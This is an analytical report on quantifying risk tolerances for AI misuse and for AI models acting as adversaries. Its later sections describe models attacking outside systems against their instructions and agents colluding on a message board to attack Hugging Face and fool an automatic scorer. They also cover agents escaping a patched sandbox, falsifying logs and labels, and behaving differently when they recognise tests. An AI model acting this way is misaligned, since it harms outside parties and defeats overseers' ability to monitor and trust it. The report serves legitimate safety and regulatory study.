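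Even an advisory number needs a defined period and baseline. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit companies' planning, but note that it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The baseline is disputed. If companies may assume that their competitors will soon release equally dangerous models, every company can argue that its own model adds little risk.

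Risk tolerances in other industries vary too widely to be much help in choosing one for AI misuse. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

### Four terms in a misuse estimate

An estimate of the harm that a model adds has at least four terms:

added harm per year = serious attempts per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success with the model's help × harm from a success

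Suppose 20 people a year try to make a weapon, and 5 percent of them get past a model's safeguards. The model's help raises their chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and a success kills 1,000 people. (All the numbers are invented.) The model then adds 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 expected deaths a year.

This assumes that the same 20 people would have tried without the model. If another 20 try because the model exists, and those who cannot get past the safeguards give up, these 20 add 20 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 1,000, or 30 more deaths. A better model can therefore increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

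| Term | How to estimate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | Misuse reports, intelligence, expert judgement | Most suspicious users are not serious attackers, and some serious attackers use other models |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | Expert testers attack them | The result depends on the testers' skill, time and methods |
| Increase in the chance of success | Randomized trials with and without the model | Trials are slow, and companies release new models in the meantime |
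| Harm from a success | Past disasters and models of how harm spreads | The range for an epidemic is very wide |

Testing can provide useful evidence on the second and third terms, but not on the first.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a more detailed version of this method to estimate the chance that an individual or a very small group will engineer a virus and start an epidemic. The model has six terms: the number of people in each educational group, the share able to make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try, the chance that the virus spreads widely, and the number of deaths.

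His figures for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering show how much the risk depends on how many people try. He estimates that about 1 percent of the roughly 20 million such people could make such a virus without AI. In any year, about 0.03 per million of those able to would try. That gives 0.006 attempts a year, or about one every 170 years, before subtracting those that the authorities stop.

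He then assumes that AI can coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack. The share able to make a virus rises to 11 percent, and the share of those who would try doubles to 0.06 per million. The group now makes about 0.13 attempts a year, or about one every eight years. This 22-fold increase combines an 11-fold rise in ability, which a laboratory trial could test, with a doubling of willingness, which Righetti has to estimate by judgment.

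He estimates that this help from AI would raise the annual chance of an epidemic, across all groups, from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent if developers and governments added no further protections. His 90 percent ranges are 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the help and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. A limit of 0.5 percent would fall inside both ranges, so a regulator could not say with confidence that the risk was acceptable without the help or unacceptable with it.

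Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar, at 0.1 percent and 0.6 percent. This offers some reassurance that Righetti's judgements are not eccentric, but the reviewers were responding to his analysis, so their estimates are not independent evidence.

### The laboratory trial

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on whether AI increases biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has since provided much better evidence on one factor in that risk, how much a model helps novices.

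The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants worked without human guidance for up to eight weeks on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease.

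Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial could not rule out a large benefit or a large handicap from using AI.

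The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to AI. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled the five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

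The participants had trouble getting accurate help from the models, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better. Heavier AI use did not predict success at growing cells.

This is good evidence against the claim that in the summer of 2025 anyone with a chatbot could make a virus, but it doesn't show what novices can do now. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Companies have since released much more capable models, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the most harm the best models could do.

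The participants also differed from real attackers. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, which made their work easier. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined attacker could spend months learning. The trial cannot show how much a model would help someone who already had laboratory skills.

Such trials are slow, which is a problem for any regulator who wants to rely on them. The last session was in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. If a company had to wait for a similar trial before each release, the trial could take longer than the gap between models.

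### What forecasters expect

Expert forecasts can supply the terms that nobody can measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

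| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

The order of the second and third estimates is odd, because half of all non-experts being able to make influenza seems much more alarming than a high score on a test. The estimates are better read as "several times the baseline" than as precise probabilities.

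Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts had associated that test result with a fivefold increase in risk. However, o3 was one of the models in the laboratory trial that began two months later, and novices who could use it were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those who could not. A regulator who had relied on the test score alone would probably have overestimated how much the model helped novices.

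*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's related survey of 30 general forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the trial's results, the median respondent expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The virologists were furthest from the actual results, expecting 30 and 40 percent respectively.

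In this second survey, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. But a quarter of respondents put it at 0.005 percent or lower, and a quarter at 1 percent or higher. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.1 percent, a quarter of the panel would have put the risk at no more than a twentieth of the limit, and another quarter at ten times the limit or more. The definition also included laboratory accidents, so even a precise answer would not have measured the risk of deliberate misuse alone.

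Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also found that the respondents now agreed more closely. Some of this agreement may have come from seeing one another's forecasts, and the estimate they agreed on could still be wrong.

The respondents expected outbreak risk to rise by a smaller proportion than laboratory success. Asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, they raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory therefore about doubled the estimated risk, which makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid the police. The respondents expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if researchers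 repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

### A limit that nobody can show they meet

Suppose a regulator allows a model to contribute to no more than 0.001 successful catastrophic attacks a year, or one in 1,000 years. Experts think there will be between one and 100 serious attempts a year, each with a chance of success between 0.0001 and 0.01. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes per year | Compared with the limit |
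|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10 times lower |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 times higher |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 times higher |

The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, and the limit lies between them. If the company's safeguards improve enough to cut the chance of success to a tenth of its previous value, the range becomes 0.00001 to 0.1. The improvement may save many lives, but the company still cannot show that it meets the limit. To comply under every assumption in the table, it would need to make success 1,000 times less likely.

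Waiting for evidence would not help. Even if the rate never changed, the company would need about 3,000 years without a successful attack to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 0.001 per year. The highest estimate, an average of one success a year, is easier to disprove because attacks that frequent would probably become obvious within a few years. But a decade without an attack would do little to rule out the middle estimate of one in 100 years.

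A company that wanted to release its model could defend the first row of the table, and nobody could prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds create an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or require companies to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily steer the final estimate.

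This would reduce bias, but the uncertainty would remain. Suppose five assessors each estimate one stage, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all five err by that much in the same direction, the combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If their errors are independent, some will cancel, but the combined estimate could still plausibly be wrong by a factor of about 12. Assessors who share the same assumptions about terrorists are more likely to err together.

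### Fraud provides data

An AI company has much better evidence about common misuse. Suppose it reviews a random sample of 10,000 conversations and finds 50 in which its model helped with fraud. The rate is 0.5 percent, with a statistical uncertainty range of only about 0.4 to 0.6 percent. If the company changes its safeguards and finds 20 such conversations in another random sample of 10,000, the rate has clearly fallen. A regulator could set a limit of 0.3 percent and check compliance every month.

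The count would still miss fraud that the reviewers failed to recognise, because a message asking a customer to confirm a payment may be honest or criminal, depending on who sends it. Fraudsters could also move to another company's model, which would improve the first company's figures without protecting anyone. But banks and the police record many of the losses, so officials could check whether total fraud had also fallen. Fraudsters adapt too, but cases are frequent enough that a company can discover a new tactic and update its estimate within weeks.

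Cyber attacks lie between fraud and engineered epidemics in how much data analysts have. They are frequent enough to provide some, but the most damaging ones are rare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack. For each one, the researchers first estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence and past cases. They then choose measurable signs of how much an AI model would help an attacker and use them to adjust the estimate for each part of the attack. A computer simulation combines these estimates into a range for the total risk.

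Nine cyber security experts took part in a Delphi study, in which specialists typically give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers also used AI models to produce estimates, which a human expert checked for implausible values. The method makes each assumption visible, so a critic can change one and recalculate the risk. It is most reliable when there are many past cases similar to the attack in question. For an attack that no criminal has yet carried out, the estimate depends mostly on the experts' judgment.

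A numeric limit on AI misuse could use measured rates for fraud and some common cyber crimes. Applying the same kind of limit to an engineered epidemic would give the false impression that both risks had been measured the same way.

### When attackers share a method

A limit on expected successes also hides how the attempts depend on one another. In the earlier example of 100 people who each have a 1 percent chance of getting past a model's safeguards, the expected number of successes is one whether they work independently or share a method, but the outcomes are very different:

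| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success | Number of successes if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Each person works independently | 63% | Usually one or two |
| All use one shared method, which has a 1% chance of working | 1% | 100 |

A regulator who limits the expected number of successes would treat these cases as equal. A regulator who limits the chance of any success would prefer the second, and one who fears many simultaneous attacks would prefer the first. The regulator has to decide which of these outcomes the tolerance limits before choosing a number.

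Once an attacker publishes a working method, each later attempt could have a nearly 100 percent chance of success, even though the company's last safety report listed that chance as 1 percent.

An estimate can also become outdated as the wider world changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts of a deadly global catastrophe related to AI were about five times higher for rapid AI progress than for slow progress. Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. A tolerance based on current defences could therefore be too generous for next year's models.

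### A limit for a specified attacker

A regulator can avoid estimating the number of attempts by limiting the probability that an attempt, once made, succeeds. Security engineers do this when they test a nuclear plant against a described group of attackers. For AI, the regulator would specify the attackers and what counts as success. It might require that no more than 5 percent of three-person teams with a trained biologist, $10,000 and 100 hours can obtain usable answers to a set of dangerous test questions.

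A company could test a numeric limit on the success rate of deliberate misuse by having independent teams attempt it. If 59 teams all failed, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate was below 5 percent. Showing that the rate was below 1 percent would take about 300 failures in a row, which would be very expensive with skilled human teams.

The teams would also have to use different methods. If all 59 tried variations on the same ten tricks, the evidence might be little stronger than that from ten independent attempts. Ten failures show only that the success rate is probably below about 26 percent. A test with fewer teams but more varied methods could therefore be more informative.

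The regulator could learn more by recording how long each team took to succeed. Suppose the fastest team needs 80 hours to get past the safeguards, and the company usually detects and blocks such behaviour within 20 hours. The company then has a margin of 60 hours, much like a nuclear plant whose walls delay intruders longer than the guards take to arrive. The comparison is fair only if the test teams behave as suspiciously as real attackers would, and if a blocked attacker cannot continue from a new account.

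This kind of limit has to expire, so a company should repeat the tests when it releases a more capable model or when someone publishes a new way around the safeguards. If anyone can download a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, so the regulator would have to assume that attackers succeed and limit the dangerous capability itself.

Like a nuclear site's P(E), a conditional limit does not show whether the annual risk is acceptable. Whoever decides how strict the limit should be still has to judge roughly how many attackers there might be.

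The regulator can make that judgement better than the company, because it has access to government intelligence and does not profit from the model's release. It could use a wide range of estimates to choose one limit for all models with similar capabilities. Each company would then have to show only that its safeguards met the limit.

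## What changes when the AI model itself may be the adversary?

A developer can run an AI model thousands of times before release and count how often it attacks, which nuclear regulators cannot do with terrorists. But the measured rate holds only for situations like the tests, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently. Measured rates are therefore a good basis for limiting frequent, minor misbehaviour. For the gravest harms, it is safer to assume that the model is hostile and check whether it could cause them.

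OpenAI already treats the model itself as a separate danger. In explaining the safeguards on Astra, it says severe cyber harm could come from malicious people using the model or from the model taking unauthorised actions itself. Its governance framework also covers some models that only its staff use, because such a model might get around the company's oversight.

### Part component, part attacker

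Engineers can test an AI model much as they would a pump, by repeating the same task, counting the failures, then changing one condition and counting again. But like an attacker, the model can also pursue a goal, look for a way past an obstacle and behave differently when its input looks like a test.

Most of the misbehaviour seen so far looks more like cheating than malice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a task's goal that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope. Every model AISI had tested for this in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked.

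Security barriers have to hold whatever the adversary's motive, but the motive affects how often an adversary tries to get past them. Unlike a terrorist, an AI model usually obeys an instruction not to try.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI measured the effect of such an instruction on GPT-6 Astra. Gooding describes the experiment in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and it also appears in OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model. AISI gave Astra hard cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the result of every action, so Astra could not harm anyone.

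When the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited internet use, Astra targeted simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent). With only two cases, the true rate under the prohibition could be from about 0.05 to 1.4 percent, but chance cannot explain a drop this large.

On September 28, 2026, AISI published further simulations comparing Astra with two earlier OpenAI models. It counted completed supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply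 telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The 29.2 percent does not estimate how likely Astra is to attack someone during ordinary work. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks, and it considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of the results.

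The two newer models ranked in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test from their order on AISI's. Gooding reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time on OpenAI's test and Astra never did. A regulator with a limit of 10 percent would have passed Astra and failed Sol on that test, and done the opposite on AISI's. The regulator would have to choose a test before setting a limit, and that choice could decide which model reaches the market.

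### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a real company during an internal evaluation of how well they could exploit software flaws. The evaluation used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the models as agents, copies that each work through a task on their own, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless set up a shared message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research prototype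 did most of this, and Sol also took part.

The agents were trying to pass the evaluation. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that unsolved group. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

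The agents also got past a repaired defence. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied them with software packages. It blocked the weaknesses they had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents began exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet. Replacing a faulty valve makes the same breakdown less likely, but an agent with an impossible task still has a reason to look for another way to reach the internet after one flaw is blocked.

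Engineers can at least investigate why a model misbehaved more directly than they could with a terrorist. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating or for probing the systems around them, which reinforced the behavior. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

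METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied on data the company supplied, and sorted through it with AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not question the prototype. The scale of the attack is therefore better established than the attacking agents' reasons for it.

The records were not entirely trustworthy. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, METR found that agents had falsified the record of their actions, although only in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, so the two accounts may refer to different logs. Unlike a pump, a model may be able to alter the record of its own failures, so anyone who counts those failures has to check that it could not have done so.

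### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^3,000

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model fails in at most about 0.1 percent of runs. For other records with no failures, such as years without an attack on a reactor, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

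| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column shows what the tests cannot rule out and is not a forecast. Ten thousand failures may be tolerable if each is a false claim to have finished a task, but not if each is an attack on another company.

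The second row matches a real test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a research task that involved labelling data. Gooding reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In 20,000 further runs, Apollo explained the harm that inaccurate data could cause, and Astra falsified no labels. Even this unusually large test can't rule out 1,500 failures in 10 million runs, and its result applies only to that task with that explanation.

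### Copies do not fail independently

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to share the same weaknesses, so repeated runs of one scenario, like test teams that all try the same tricks, add less evidence than their number suggests. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

effective runs = runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 30 scenarios with 100 runs each. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 275 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the bound is about 10 percent. We cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, because every scenario gave the same result.

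Copies can also influence one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90 percent of them joined the attack. These agents had chosen to use the board, so they do not represent all the agents that OpenAI was running. Still, a test that ran each copy alone would have missed the influence of the others.

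Counting incidents has a related problem, because one run can produce several. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks, for a total of 122 runs. Some agents acted against real people and organisations outside the networks. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving Sol. Since some of these events could have come from the same run, dividing 19 by 122 would not give a failure rate.

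### Tests that the model can recognise

Running more tests will not help if they differ from real use in a way that affects the model's behaviour. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, and in 50.6 percent at the maximum. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment (how well it follows its developers' intentions).

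Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 1,500 of the 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, which doubles the upper bound to 0.2 percent. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognised all 3,000, the developer would have learned nothing about how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real.

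A simulation can also exaggerate the danger, since a model may attack because it thinks that nothing around it is real. This is somewhat reassuring only if the model can tell a simulation from a real environment. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. It would be misleading to treat four in 9.2 million, or about one in 2.3 million, as the failure rate. All four incidents occurred in evaluations that one outside partner had built. The rate when that particular mistake is present could be much higher, and many of the other transcripts may have given the model no similar opportunity.

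Opportunity matters most for rare, serious harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. They cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that their method might not catch this. If one real task in 1,000 offered such an opportunity and no test did, the model could pass any number of tests and still have 10,000 opportunities in 10 million tasks.

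Developers accept that test results have limits. In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model trained on a test, or on something very similar, may have learned to pass it without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

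### Limiting the rate or assuming a hostile model

A regulator could limit how often a model misbehaves on an agreed set of tasks. If the limit were one unauthorised action in 10,000 runs, a developer could show compliance by completing about 30,000 independent runs without an unauthorised action. Such a limit would suit routine work. In a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, reviewers' systems raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. This is useful evidence of improvement on this kind of work, and OpenAI can repeat the comparison with each new model.

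A measured rate can also help a developer choose safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce its tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. A limit should therefore apply to the model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards.

The alternative is to assume that the model is hostile, without estimating how often that happens, just as a design basis threat assumes a human attacker. The regulator would state what the model can do, how many copies are running, how long they have and what access they start with. The developer would then have to show that those copies could not cause a specified harm, such as taking over the systems that train the next model. An AI agent often has passwords and permission to change files, so the closest human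 equivalent is an insider.

Testers can measure much of the capability that a design basis threat would need to describe for an AI adversary. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. The median successful attack took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

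The network was small, nobody was watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so these figures do not describe an attack on a typical company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. The result does show how quickly a description of the assumed model could come to understate the threat. A developer that had based its defences on Sol would have had to revise them for Astra.

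The number of copies also matters. METR judged that the agents on the message board reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A regulator who tested only one copy and then allowed a thousand to communicate would underestimate the adversary.

OpenAI's lessons from the incident favour this second approach. OpenAI advises organisations to assume that models may find unknown flaws and attack the security controls, and to use several controls that do not depend on one another. Controls that rely on the same server can fail together. In July, the agents used one package server both to exchange messages and to reach the internet.

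Assuming the model is hostile works less well when it needs dangerous access to do its job. A hostile model with permission to change a hospital's software could damage it, so a strict regulator would have to withdraw the permission or require a person to approve every important change. If these restrictions would make the model useless, the regulator has to rely partly on evidence that the model usually behaves well.

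A developer can combine the two kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a coding assistant, the developer might use measured rates to argue that unwanted changes to a customer's files are rare, and assume the model is hostile when arguing that the assistant cannot reach other customers' files.

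If a developer keeps its argument from measured behaviour separate from its argument that its barriers could hold a hostile model, it can see which one a new model has weakened. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, which would strengthen the first argument. But Astra can also take over a network that Sol could not, so the developer would have to prove the second argument again.
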